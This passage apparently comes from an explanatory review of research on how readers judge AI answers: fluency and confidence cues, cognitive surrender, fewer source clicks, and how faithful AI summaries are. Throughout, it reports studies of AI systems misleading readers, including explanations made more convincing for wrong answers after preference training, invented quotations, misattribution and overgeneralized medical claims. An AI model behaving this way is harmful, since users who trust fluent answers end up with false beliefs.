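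A stable answer can be wrong. Slocum and colleagues' model, trained on documents claiming that cakes bake at 450°F, often defended that claim under questioning, and it might well receive a strong certificate for recommending 450°F over 350°F. Vardi and Sedoc point out that a model may switch between two options because they are about equally good, so an unstable answer isn't always a fault.

The result also depends on which changes the tester tries. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on nearly 3,000 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, little more than the verdicts varied without any edits. Retelling the dispute from another point of view altered 24.3%. In more than a third of the disputes,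 the verdict stayed the same after the small edits but changed after the retelling, so a certificate based only on small edits would have passed them.

Changing the format of the request, such as whether the explanation came before the verdict, had an even larger effect. Verdicts matched across formats only 67.6% of the time, a kappa of 0.55. A retelling might justify a different verdict because it can change what a reader would reasonably infer about the people involved. It is much harder to see why the order of verdict and explanation should affect who was at fault.

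Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a certificate can cover only some of the possible variations, and that gaps in coverage can only make a recommendation look better supported than it is. The certificate is therefore more useful for finding recommendations to distrust than for approving the rest.

### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement with human judges is most informative about a model's accuracy when the judges are nearly always right. Omar and colleagues could check this on one of their datasets because it had an independent answer key. The dataset consisted of small photographs, which the average person labelled with 94% accuracy. They tested 45 combinations of model and prompt. Of the nine that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed their test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. On this dataset, a researcher with only the human labels would have made almost the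 same decisions as one with the answer key.

With less accurate judges, it matters whether the model makes its errors independently of theirs. If it does, the two agree when both are right or when both happen to be wrong, so $a=hm+(1-h)(1-m)$. Solving for the model's accuracy gives

$$m=\frac{a+h-1}{2h-1}$$

If the readers are right about 80% of Ledger stories and the model agrees with them on 74%, independent errors would make the model 90% accurate. Without that assumption, its accuracy could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. If agreement were 85%, the same calculation would give an impossible accuracy of 108%, so the errors could not be independent. Models learn from human writing and often from human ratings, so independence is a strong assumption, particularly on subjects with popular misconceptions.

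The test cases also need to resemble the ones the model will be used on. When Calderon and colleagues had models assess photographs of skin lesions, every model tested on the images passed on colour features but struggled with shape, such as whether a lesion was symmetrical. A clinic that saw only the average across features could easily trust a model with features it judges poorly. Rare cases, like the bad labels in BLiMP, barely affect the overall rate, so they need their own test too.

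When the truth can be established, even a small set of verified answers helps more than a large number of uncertain human labels. Suppose a reporter spends a month establishing the facts behind 100 randomly chosen Ledger stories, and the model is right about 90 of them. Its accuracy on stories like these is probably between about 84% and 96%. If the reporter instead collected ten thousand more labels from readers who are right 80% of the time, and the model again agreed with 85% of them, its accuracy could still be anywhere from 65% to 95%.

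## Why fluent answers can stop readers from checking

Most people who read a chatbot's answer don't already know whether it is correct, so they have to decide from the text itself whether to believe it or look further. Long before chatbots existed, psychologists found that people make such decisions partly on cues unrelated to the evidence, such as how easy a statement is to read.

### Ease of reading and repetition

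Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) varied it by changing the colour of the text. They showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, some in colours that stood out and others in paler ones such as yellow. The students judged the easily visible statements true more often than chance, and the paler ones true at chance level. Reber and Schwarz concluded that ease of reading affects whether people judge a statement true, regardless of how often they have seen it.

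Repetition also makes statements seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In 1977, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino had students rate 60 plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Twenty statements appeared each time, and their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.6 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of the new statements stayed about the same. Repeated statements are easier to process, and Reber and Schwarz were the first to test whether this ease explains the effect, according to Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011).

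The two effects differ in size. A 2010 meta-analysis of 70 studies by Dechêne and colleagues put the effect of repetition at $d=0.49$, or about half a standard deviation. For colour, Reber and Schwarz's experiment gives only $d=0.13$. If the ratings in both groups follow normal curves with the same spread, the chance that a random rating from the higher group beats one from the lower group is

$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

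where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives 64% for repetition and 54% for colour, compared with 50% for no effect. Easy reading alone is therefore a weak influence, at least when it comes from colour.

Relying on fluency can also be sensible. *Reversing the Truth Effect* proposes that people do so because they have learned that fluent statements tend to be true. People who know where a city is give the same answer, while mistaken people give many different ones, so the true answer is usually the one we hear most and so find easiest to process. In one of the paper's experiments, participants first learned to associate fluency with falsehood, and then judged fluent statements less true than disfluent ones.

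How far a cue should change a reader's mind depends on how much more often it accompanies truth than falsehood:

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{fluent})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{fluent})}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{false})}$$

Suppose people write smoothly 80% of the time when they are right about a subject and 40% of the time when they are wrong. A reader who is 50% confident that a person's answer is right should become 67% confident on seeing that it is smoothly written. If a language model writes smoothly 98% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, a smooth answer from it should leave her at 50%. Trusting smooth writing more works reasonably well with human writers but would mislead her with this model.

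Smooth text may have less effect on belief when all of it is smooth. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* describes the hypothesis that ease increases belief when it is unexpected, as when a legible statement follows several that were hard to read. If that is right, a clear paragraph in a badly written report would gain more from its clarity than one more clear answer from a chatbot. But ease also makes people like things more, as Wänke and Hansen (2015) point out in *Relative Processing Fluency*, so it could affect which source a reader goes back to.

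### Confident wording

People often treat confidence as a sign of competence, a habit that psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone tested it in 2004 with two imaginary financial advisers who estimated the chance that various shares would rise. One gave moderate, well-calibrated estimates, and the other gave more extreme, overconfident ones. Participants tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think he had been right more often.

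Confidence is a useful cue to accuracy when speakers lose credibility for being confident and wrong. Tenney and colleagues found in 2007 that an error in testimony damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. After an error, a less confident witness could seem more credible than a confident one. Listeners can only make this correction if they discover the error. Someone who asks a chatbot about the Tarn Valley Ledger and never looks further won't discover any errors in the answer, so the chatbot's confident tone won't make her trust it less.

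### Why a complete answer makes searching less worthwhile

A reader with a list of search results has to open some of them to get an answer. Once she has a complete answer, any further searching is only a check. Let $p$ be the probability she gives to the answer being right, $d$ the chance that a check would reveal an error, $L$ the cost of acting on an error and $c$ the cost of checking. The check is worthwhile if

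$$(1-p)\,d\,L>c$$

Suppose an editor has asked who owns the Ledger. A mistake would take her an hour to fix, and a five-minute search would catch 80% of errors. If she thinks the answer has a 70% chance of being right, a search saves her $0.3\times0.8\times60=14.4$ minutes on average, which is more than the five minutes it takes, so she should search. If she thinks the chance is 95%, a search saves only 2.4 minutes, so she should move on.

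Accepting an answer without checking it is reasonable if the answer really is 95% likely to be right. It is a mistake if the true figure is 70% and smooth, confident wording made it seem like 95%. This makes it hard to study overreliance, which means accepting a wrong output when checking would have revealed the error. A drop in checking is not enough to show overreliance, because researchers also need to know whether people trust the system more than its accuracy warrants.

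### What readers think a model knows

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. For each of 40 questions, participants estimated the chance that the model's answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they took from its output probabilities and did not show to participants.

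When comparing a right answer with a wrong one, the models' confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. For participants who read the models' ordinary explanations, the figure was only 59% to 60%, and guessing would give 50%. The models' confidence therefore contained information about likely errors that was missing from their explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated how often the models were right.

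In a second experiment, the researchers separately varied how sure the model sounded and how much it wrote. Participants trusted explanations that began "I am not sure" less than those that began "I am sure". They trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than an answer with only a statement of confidence. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115 words for long explanations, 34 for short ones and 9 for answers without an explanation. The extra text did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. But the longer explanations also gave more reasons, so length alone may not explain the result.

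The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, by keeping only the responses where it already did. For these responses, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no better, though, probably because few of them knew the subjects. A warning that an answer is doubtful is much more useful to someone who can look up the correct answer or skip the question.

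### When the chatbot is wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers that people can check in their heads. In its best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost \$1.10 together, the bat costs \$1 more than the ball, and the reader must find the price of the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost \$1.10 and the total would be \$1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

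In the first of three experiments, 359 people answered seven such questions, and about two thirds of them could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It gave a short explanation in both cases. Participants with access opened the chat for just over half the questions. When they did, they followed correct advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time.

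| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, and their confidence did not fall significantly when they received more wrong advice.

Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over one step, such as a sum, but stays in charge of the reasoning. The puzzles suit their argument because people can check an answer in seconds without outside information. Even so, following the wrong advice may have been reasonable at first, since most people's experience suggests that chatbots can solve such puzzles.

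The experiment also contains a result in the chatbot's favour. If it was right half the time, people with access got about 51% of answers right on average, compared with 46% for those without. With a chatbot that is right on a share $q$ of questions, and users who behave as these did, accuracy would be

$$0.315+q\,(0.710-0.315)$$

This is higher than 45.8% whenever $q$ is above about 36%. People who would have done badly alone can therefore surrender their judgement to a fairly bad adviser and still do better on average. They do worse on the questions the adviser gets wrong.

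A third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether payment and feedback would help people reject wrong advice. Half the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92% compared with 88%), so they were more selective rather than more suspicious. Because they received both money and feedback, it is unclear which mattered more. They still followed most of the wrong advice, even though many had by then seen the chatbot make mistakes.

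Marcoccia and colleagues, who found that people answering film questions were far less willing to admit ignorance when AI answers were available, also found a similar rise in confidence. In one of their experiments without payment for accuracy, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% but raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. In another, where the AI's answer appeared on the screen automatically, the share of questions that people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%, so the effect does not depend on people choosing to ask. The experiments used an error-prone model. GPT-5.5 and other stronger models often answered all but the hardest question correctly when the researchers tried them, so the drop in accuracy is not an estimate of how current chatbots affect their users.

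### AI fact-checks that did not help

An AI answer can also affect belief when people have not asked for one and already have a story in front of them. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw a fact-check by ChatGPT under each headline, some could click to see it, some saw human fact-checks, and some saw none. The researchers measured discernment:

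$$\text{discernment}=\text{share of true headlines believed}-\text{share of false headlines believed}$$

Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact-checks had no significant effect, although it correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines. It did much worse on the true ones, labelling three true, four false and 13 uncertain. When it labelled a true headline false, belief in the headline fell by 13 points among people who had to see the fact-check.

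When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, readers' belief in it rose by 9 points. If readers took uncertainty as a reason for doubt, the confidence heuristic would predict a fall. Perhaps they had seen ChatGPT call so many other headlines false that they took "unsure" as mild support. Only two false headlines got this response, so the result may be partly due to those particular stories.

People who chose to see ChatGPT's fact-checks were more likely to believe false headlines than people who chose not to, even when ChatGPT had correctly called the headlines false. This doesn't show that seeing the fact-checks made people believe the headlines, because people decided whether to look and may have been most curious about headlines they already found believable.

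These results show that people responded to a fact-check's content, including its mistakes. They don't show that ChatGPT's smooth prose was responsible, because the human fact-checks also differed from ChatGPT's in accuracy and wording, and participants knew when a fact-check came from ChatGPT. Newer models make fewer errors than the GPT-3.5 version used here, but GPT-5.4 mini still rated true PolitiFact claims too harshly, so the problem with true headlines may remain.

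### Learning from summaries and from links

Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants to study what people do with an answer after reading it. Participants typically learned about a topic from an AI summary or web links and then wrote advice for someone else. Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, describes several of these experiments. In the first, 1,104 people used either ChatGPT or Google to research how to plant a vegetable garden.

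In the second experiment, all 1,979 participants got the same results, but some saw them as a set of linked websites and others as a ChatGPT-style summary, so differences between the groups couldn't come from one group finding better facts. Across the experiments, people who learned from summaries spent less time learning, reported learning less and put less thought into their advice, which was shorter and less original. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that, in a separate test, 1,501 evaluators who did not know how the writers had learned rated this advice less helpful and less trustworthy.

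Adding live web links to the summaries did not remove the difference. Melumad explains in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* that people who had received a summary were not motivated to dig into the sources. This fits the calculation about the editor, because the links make checking easier but don't make the reader think she needs to check. The finding also suggests that most people won't use citations just because they appear beside an answer.

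In *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) found a similar trade-off among 91 students who researched nanoparticles in sunscreen. Those who used ChatGPT put in less mental effort than those who used Google, but their work had less depth. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they gained, and interprets this as large-scale cognitive surrender. It reports that calculators did not produce the same loss. But the same pattern could appear if students followed the AI's reasoning carefully and then had too little practice to remember it.

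None of these studies measured whether people noticed false claims. Shallow learning could make errors harder to spot later, but someone who reads one accurate summary may end up with fewer false beliefs than someone who reads five bad websites.

### How far the experiments isolate fluency

Quattrociocchi's account of epistemia gives plausible wording a central role, so it matters whether the wording or something else caused these effects.

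| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Reber and Schwarz | Colour of the text | Very little, though the statements were short and had no named source |
| Steyvers and colleagues, stated confidence | How sure the model sounded | The hedged explanations sometimes gave reasons for doubt |
| Steyvers and colleagues, length | How much the model wrote | The longer explanations gave more reasons |
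| Shaw and Nave | Access to a chatbot and whether it was right | Convenience, confident wording and trust in AI |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Access to an AI answer | The same, though displaying the answer removed the need to ask |
| Melumad and Yun, second experiment | Summary or links | Smoother text, and less need to combine sources |

Only Reber and Schwarz isolate the effect of ease of reading, and they found it to be small. Steyvers and colleagues come close to isolating the effect of stated confidence. The large effects in the chatbot experiments come from having an answer at all, and might have been nearly as large if the answers had been clumsily worded. A single word such as "blue" can answer a question about the colour of a uniform, and smooth prose would probably add little to it.

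A better test would show people the same chatbot claims and reasons, written in either easy or awkward sentences. It would separately vary how confident the answer sounded and whether it appeared automatically, and record whether people opened a source, changed a wrong answer or declined to answer. If awkward sentences made little difference, the theory would need to give more weight to convenience and trust and less to fluency.

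### What fewer clicks can show

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) measured how often people follow links outside the laboratory, using the browsing records of 900 American adults who had agreed to share them. It found that when a search page had an AI summary, users clicked on a traditional result in only 8% of visits. The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* reports that the figure was 15% for pages without a summary, and that users followed a source link inside the summary about 1% of the time. The data cover nearly 69,000 searches in March 2025, and Google has changed its AI search features since then.

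Part of the gap may come from the questions people ask. Suppose users click on 5% of searches for a quick fact and 20% of searches for something to read, whether or not a summary appears. If quick facts make up 80% of the searches with a summary and a third of those without one, the click rates will be

$$0.8\times5\%+0.2\times20\%=8\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tfrac13\times5\%+\tfrac23\times20\%=15\%$$

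These invented shares reproduce Pew's figures exactly, even though the summaries in this example have no effect. Real summaries probably do reduce clicks, but we can't tell by how much from the comparison alone.

Clicks are also a poor measure of checking. Before summaries existed, people mostly clicked to get an answer, and they weren't checking anything if they simply believed the first result they opened. Even when no summary appeared, 85% of searches in Pew's data led to no click on a result. A reader can check an answer without clicking, by comparing it with what she knows or searching again in different words. Experiments by Aslett and colleagues showed that people who search for more information sometimes end up believing a false story they had rejected.

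If only 1% of visits lead to a cited page, most readers who see a false sentence with a source beside it will never find out that the source doesn't support it. To learn whether summaries reduce checking, researchers would have to show or hide them at random, include some known errors and count how many people caught.

### Whether a justification helps readers find errors

Chatbots often explain their answers, which should in principle give a reader something to check. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether these explanations help people and other models tell right answers from wrong ones. They first recorded whether a rater judged each answer correctly without the explanation. Combined with whether the answer was right, this gives four groups, and their score is the average share of correct verdicts across the groups once the rater has read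 the explanation:

$$v_{\text{bal}}=\tfrac14\left(v_{\text{wrong, missed}}+v_{\text{wrong, caught}}+v_{\text{right, rejected}}+v_{\text{right, accepted}}\right)$$

For example, $v_{\text{wrong, missed}}$ covers wrong answers that the rater accepted before seeing the explanation. A rater who accepts every answer scores 0 on both groups of wrong answers and 1 on both groups of right ones, for an overall score of 0.5.

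In a small study, 19 students judged answers to competition-style maths problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation. The difference, about four judgements out of 152, could easily be chance, but the result gives no sign that the explanations helped.

The main tests used three language models as raters, and their verdicts agreed moderately with the students'. Further training on preferences often made a model's explanations of wrong answers more convincing. On school maths problems, raters who read explanations from an early version of Tulu 3.1 caught 72% of the wrong answers they had previously missed. With explanations from the version trained on preferences, they caught 60%. Raters also tended to catch a smaller share when the explanations came from more accurate models. But more accurate models make their mistakes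 on harder questions, so some of those errors would be harder to spot regardless of the explanation.

Rewriting the explanations in simpler, more formal or more structured language had mixed results, and all three styles worsened scores on the school maths problems. Making the model sound less certain when its internal confidence was low also did little. This seems to conflict with Steyvers and colleagues' finding that matching the wording to the model's confidence helps. The two studies used different raters, and Zhu and colleagues found that hedging every answer worked about as well as hedging only the doubtful ones. In their tests, the models often failed to detect their own errors.

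New information helped. For maths, the researchers compared an explanation with several other attempts at the same problem and rewrote it to point out disagreements, which raised scores by 0.02 to 0.08. This didn't work reliably for factual questions, so they had a stronger model check each claim and mark the doubtful ones, which raised scores by 0.03 to 0.09. The gains are modest, and the second method requires a checker with more knowledge than the model it checks, which a company could use to answer the question directly.

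### Doubt about AI and dialogues that correct false beliefs

People don't always trust AI text. In two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third the size of the effect of labelling a headline false. Becoming equally suspicious of true and false headlines doesn't help readers tell them apart, so it is a poor substitute for checking.

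Readers who distrust AI text also need a label that shows when a model wrote it. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 people, who could not reliably distinguish text by six language models from text by people. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable judged more accurately. The paper also reports that accuracy fell after about 30 judgements in a row, but participants averaged only about two each, so few can have made that many.

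Fluent AI text can also make beliefs more accurate. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and their evidence for it. Many of them then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to that evidence. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 of the model's claims and rated 99.2% true and none false.

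The result counts against the view that persuasive AI text is harmful in itself. A reliabilist would welcome it, since the process left people with fewer false beliefs. Quattrociocchi's group could reply that the participants may not have checked the model's claims any more than they had checked the conspiracy theory's. Costello and his co-authors measured what participants believed, not whether they checked the claims, so their data cannot settle this. A model's skill at answering a person's particular evidence would presumably also help it argue for something false.

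### Designs that restore checking

One group of remedies, called cognitive forcing functions, makes people think before they accept an answer. An interface might ask users to decide for themselves before showing the AI's answer, or make them wait for it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that such designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's recommendation did. But participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best, which gives companies a reason not to use them.

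*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies the idea to AI-assisted writing. Participants received an AI-generated plan and a draft, and some had to respond to prompts about the plan's assumptions or "what if" scenarios. These prompts have no right or wrong answers. They may encourage a writer to reconsider the plan, but answering a prompt is not evidence that she noticed a false sentence in the draft.

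Extra friction may make people reject good answers along with bad ones. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which interventions reduced overreliance without making people better at deciding when to rely on AI. Money and feedback did improve these decisions in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, where participants accepted more right advice and rejected more wrong advice. A chatbot company could give users similar feedback by showing how often its past answers of the same kind were right, but only for questions that someone has later checked.

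Sources may help when people have a reason to look at them. In a 2025 experiment with 308 participants, Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers from a chatbot. People relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. An interface could reveal similar contradictions by showing where several attempts at a question disagree, instead of presenting one polished answer.

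Designers could also slow readers down only when an answer is doubtful. Suppose a newsroom gets 100 answers a day from a model and five are wrong. A check takes three minutes and catches a wrong answer 80% of the time. Checking everything takes five hours and catches four errors on average, or one every 75 minutes. If a warning flags 20 answers, including four of the wrong ones, checking only those takes one hour and catches 3.2 errors on average, or one about every 19 minutes.

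The saving depends on reliable warnings, but models' signals of their own uncertainty are weakest on popular misconceptions. In this example, one wrong answer gets no flag. Reporters used to the flags may trust that answer more than they would without any warnings, so the newsroom should also check a random sample of unflagged answers.

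## How faithful AI summaries are to their sources

Most readers of an AI summary don't open the source, so they depend on what the summary keeps. Whether a person or a model does it, summarizing a 6,000-word paper in 300 words requires judgements about which findings matter, how strongly to state them and which qualifications to drop. These judgements can be wrong even if every sentence in the summary closely resembles one in the source.

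An AI summary can make a broader claim than its source supports. Suppose researchers give 120 adults with hay fever either a nasal spray or a placebo for eight weeks, and write that the spray "reduced symptoms in this trial". If a model shortens this to "the spray reduces symptoms", a result about one group of adults becomes a claim about the spray in general. A father could reasonably take that claim to cover his seven-year-old daughter or a whole summer of use, neither of which the trial tested. The broader claim may be true, but this source doesn't establish it.

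### Four types of error

The hay fever summary overgeneralizes, meaning it states a finding more broadly than the source does. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, gives a real example in *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). ChatGPT wrote that there had been only seven cases of bird flu in "the UK and Europe", when the figure was for the UK alone.

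Models also invent content. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), BBC journalists describe a Perplexity answer about a refuse collectors' strike in Birmingham. The answer quoted a union and the city council, but the quotations were not in the cited articles, and the journalists could not find them anywhere else.

A summary makes a wrong attribution when it credits real content to the wrong person or source. For example, ChatGPT credited President Zelensky with calling Ukraine's minerals deal with the United States "balanced and fair". His economy minister had said it, and the article that ChatGPT cited named her as the speaker.

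Omission is harder to define, because every summary leaves things out. It becomes an error when the missing detail would change what a reader concludes, for instance if the summary doesn't mention that the spray gave a third of the adults nosebleeds. It is also the hardest error to notice. A reader can check a suspicious quotation against the source, but nothing in the summary shows that a detail is missing.

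### Summaries of scientific papers

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often models overgeneralize. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models. Most summarized 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and the rest summarized 100 full medical articles. They counted a text as "generalized" if its conclusions made a claim about a whole category of people or things, stated a result in the present tense, or made a recommendation.

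In one summary, Llama 3.3 70B called the diabetes drug dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. The original paper concluded that two particular weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, with no effect on body mass index. Its conclusion did not mention safety.

Summaries by six of the ten models were significantly more likely than the original abstracts to contain a generalized conclusion. Those by GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models were not. The researchers also tested the effect of telling a model not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows the results for 100 medical abstracts, of which 20% already contained a generalized conclusion.

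| Share of summaries with a generalized conclusion | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee tentatively suggest that the request works like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant. They tried only one wording, and a request that named the details to keep, such as the dose and the length of the trial, might work better. Lowering the temperature setting to 0 helped, but many chat services don't let users change it.

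To compare models with people, they used summaries of the 100 full articles from NEJM Journal Watch, in which medical specialists summarize research for other doctors. These were not significantly more likely than the articles themselves to contain generalized conclusions. For the three models tested on the same articles, the odds were 4.85 times those for the human summaries. This is not the same as nearly five times as many summaries, because the odds compare the share $p$ that have a feature with the share that don't:

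$$\text{odds}=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If 20% of human summaries contained a generalized conclusion, the odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.85 gives odds of 1.21 for the models' summaries, so about 55% of them would contain one.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared wording and did not check whether each broader claim was justified. Some of the changes they counted seem minor. For example, one abstract said that coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a type of irregular heartbeat, and a model wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" it. Recommendations are more worrying because a doctor might act on them directly, but they were much rarer. Given a plain request to summarize the 200 abstracts, GPT-4 Turbo turned a specific claim into a general one in 51 cases, a past-tense result into a present-tense one in 41, and a finding into a recommendation in at most seven.

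Scientists also generalize, and 108 of the 200 abstracts already contained a generalized conclusion, including 88 of the 100 from general science journals. A faithful summary of those abstracts would repeat their broad claims, so a reader who wants to know what the evidence supports may need to read the methods and results too.

Peters and Chin-Yee also cite earlier research that found exaggeration in journal articles, press releases and health news. Journal Watch is a demanding standard by comparison, because its specialists have little reason to exaggerate, whereas a university press office wants newspapers to cover its research. A model could therefore be less careful than Journal Watch but more careful than a typical press release, though the study did not compare models with press releases.

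### Answers to questions about the news

The EBU and the BBC led an audit in which 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested how AI assistants answer questions about the news. In May and June 2025, each broadcaster put the same 30 questions, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked them to use its journalism where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them.

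They found at least one significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead a reader, in 45% of the answers, and an issue of any kind in 81%.

| Type of problem | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
| Sourcing, including missing links and claims that the cited page does not support | 31% |
| Accuracy, including direct quotations | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |

Gemini produced more than half of the sourcing problems. It had significant ones in 72% of its answers, compared with about 18% for the other three assistants together. Rates of accuracy problems were much closer, between 18% and 22% for all four. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had a significant problem with the quotations.

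The EBU report acknowledges that news organisations make similar mistakes, but the audit has no human baseline because the journalists did not rate a set of human answers in the same way. The journalists also worked for broadcasters that compete with AI assistants for audiences, although project teams checked that there was clear evidence for each significant issue.

These rates do not show how often a model would misrepresent an article that a user pasted into the chat, because an assistant answering a news question must also find sources, work out which are current and combine them. When a Canadian broadcaster asked what NATO does, Copilot answered that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. This accurately relayed a 2023 article, but it was wrong as an answer in 2025 because Sweden had joined in 2024. Missing links, which count heavily against Gemini in the audit,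 would also hardly matter to someone who already had the article.

Summarizing stories is one of several ways people use AI for news. *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026), an article on the Portuguese news site ECO, reports a Reuters Institute survey of 18,921 people in nine countries. Among those who used AI for news, 49% asked follow-up questions and 38% had it summarize a story. The audit is more relevant to those who asked follow-up questions.

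AI assistants show signs of improvement. Among the answers the BBC evaluated, the share with significant issues fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in the 2025 round, even though the BBC had used paid versions of some assistants the first time. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026.

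In January 2026, a Polish readership research company presented a smaller repeat of the EBU study, with 60 queries each to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports significant issues in 46% of answers, sourcing problems in 27% and accuracy problems in 19%. These figures are almost identical to the EBU's, but the sourcing rates are not comparable. The Polish results give "no sources" for Gemini instead of a percentage, and the 27% appears to be the average for ChatGPT and Perplexity. The EBU counted missing sources as a significant issue. If the Polish company had done the same and every Gemini answer lacked sources, its sourcing rate would have been about 52%.

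### A benchmark of 62 summarization methods

*A systematic evaluation and benchmarking of text summarization methods for biomedical literature* (Baumgärtel, Bono and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary summarizing by giving 62 methods the same 1,000 abstracts. The methods ranged from programs that copy out important sentences to recent language models. For each paper, the researchers used the authors' bullet-point highlights as the reference summary.

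They scored each method on shared words, similarity of meaning and factual consistency. The first two compare the output with the highlights, and the third compares it with the abstract. They rescaled each score by how far the method was from the average of all methods, in standard deviations, and took the mean:

$$\text{overall score}=\frac{Z_{\text{words}}+Z_{\text{meaning}}+Z_{\text{facts}}}{3}$$

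The overall ranking gives more weight to resemblance to the highlights than to faithfulness to the abstract. A method one standard deviation above average on words and meaning but average on facts would score 0.67, while a method that far above average on facts alone would score 0.33.

Shared words are also a poor guide to overgeneralization. If the highlights of the hay fever paper said "The spray reduced symptoms in this trial", three of the four words in "The spray reduces symptoms" would match. Only four of the eight words in "Trial patients had milder symptoms with the spray" would match, although this sentence is more faithful.

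General-purpose language models scored highest overall, led by two versions of Mistral Small, a medium-sized model. Older methods had most of the highest scores on factual consistency alone, largely because programs that copy sentences rarely contradict the abstract. The instructions for language models may also have affected faithfulness. They called for "essential context and nuance" without "unnecessary qualifiers", but did not specify which qualifiers were necessary.

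Eight experts rated 80 summaries, 20 from each of the two best and two worst methods in the overall ranking. They gave the two best, both Mistral models, an average of about 4.6 out of 5 for consistency with the abstract, and the two worst averages of 2.2 and 1.4. They did not rate the authors' highlights, so the 4.6 cannot be compared with a score for human writing.

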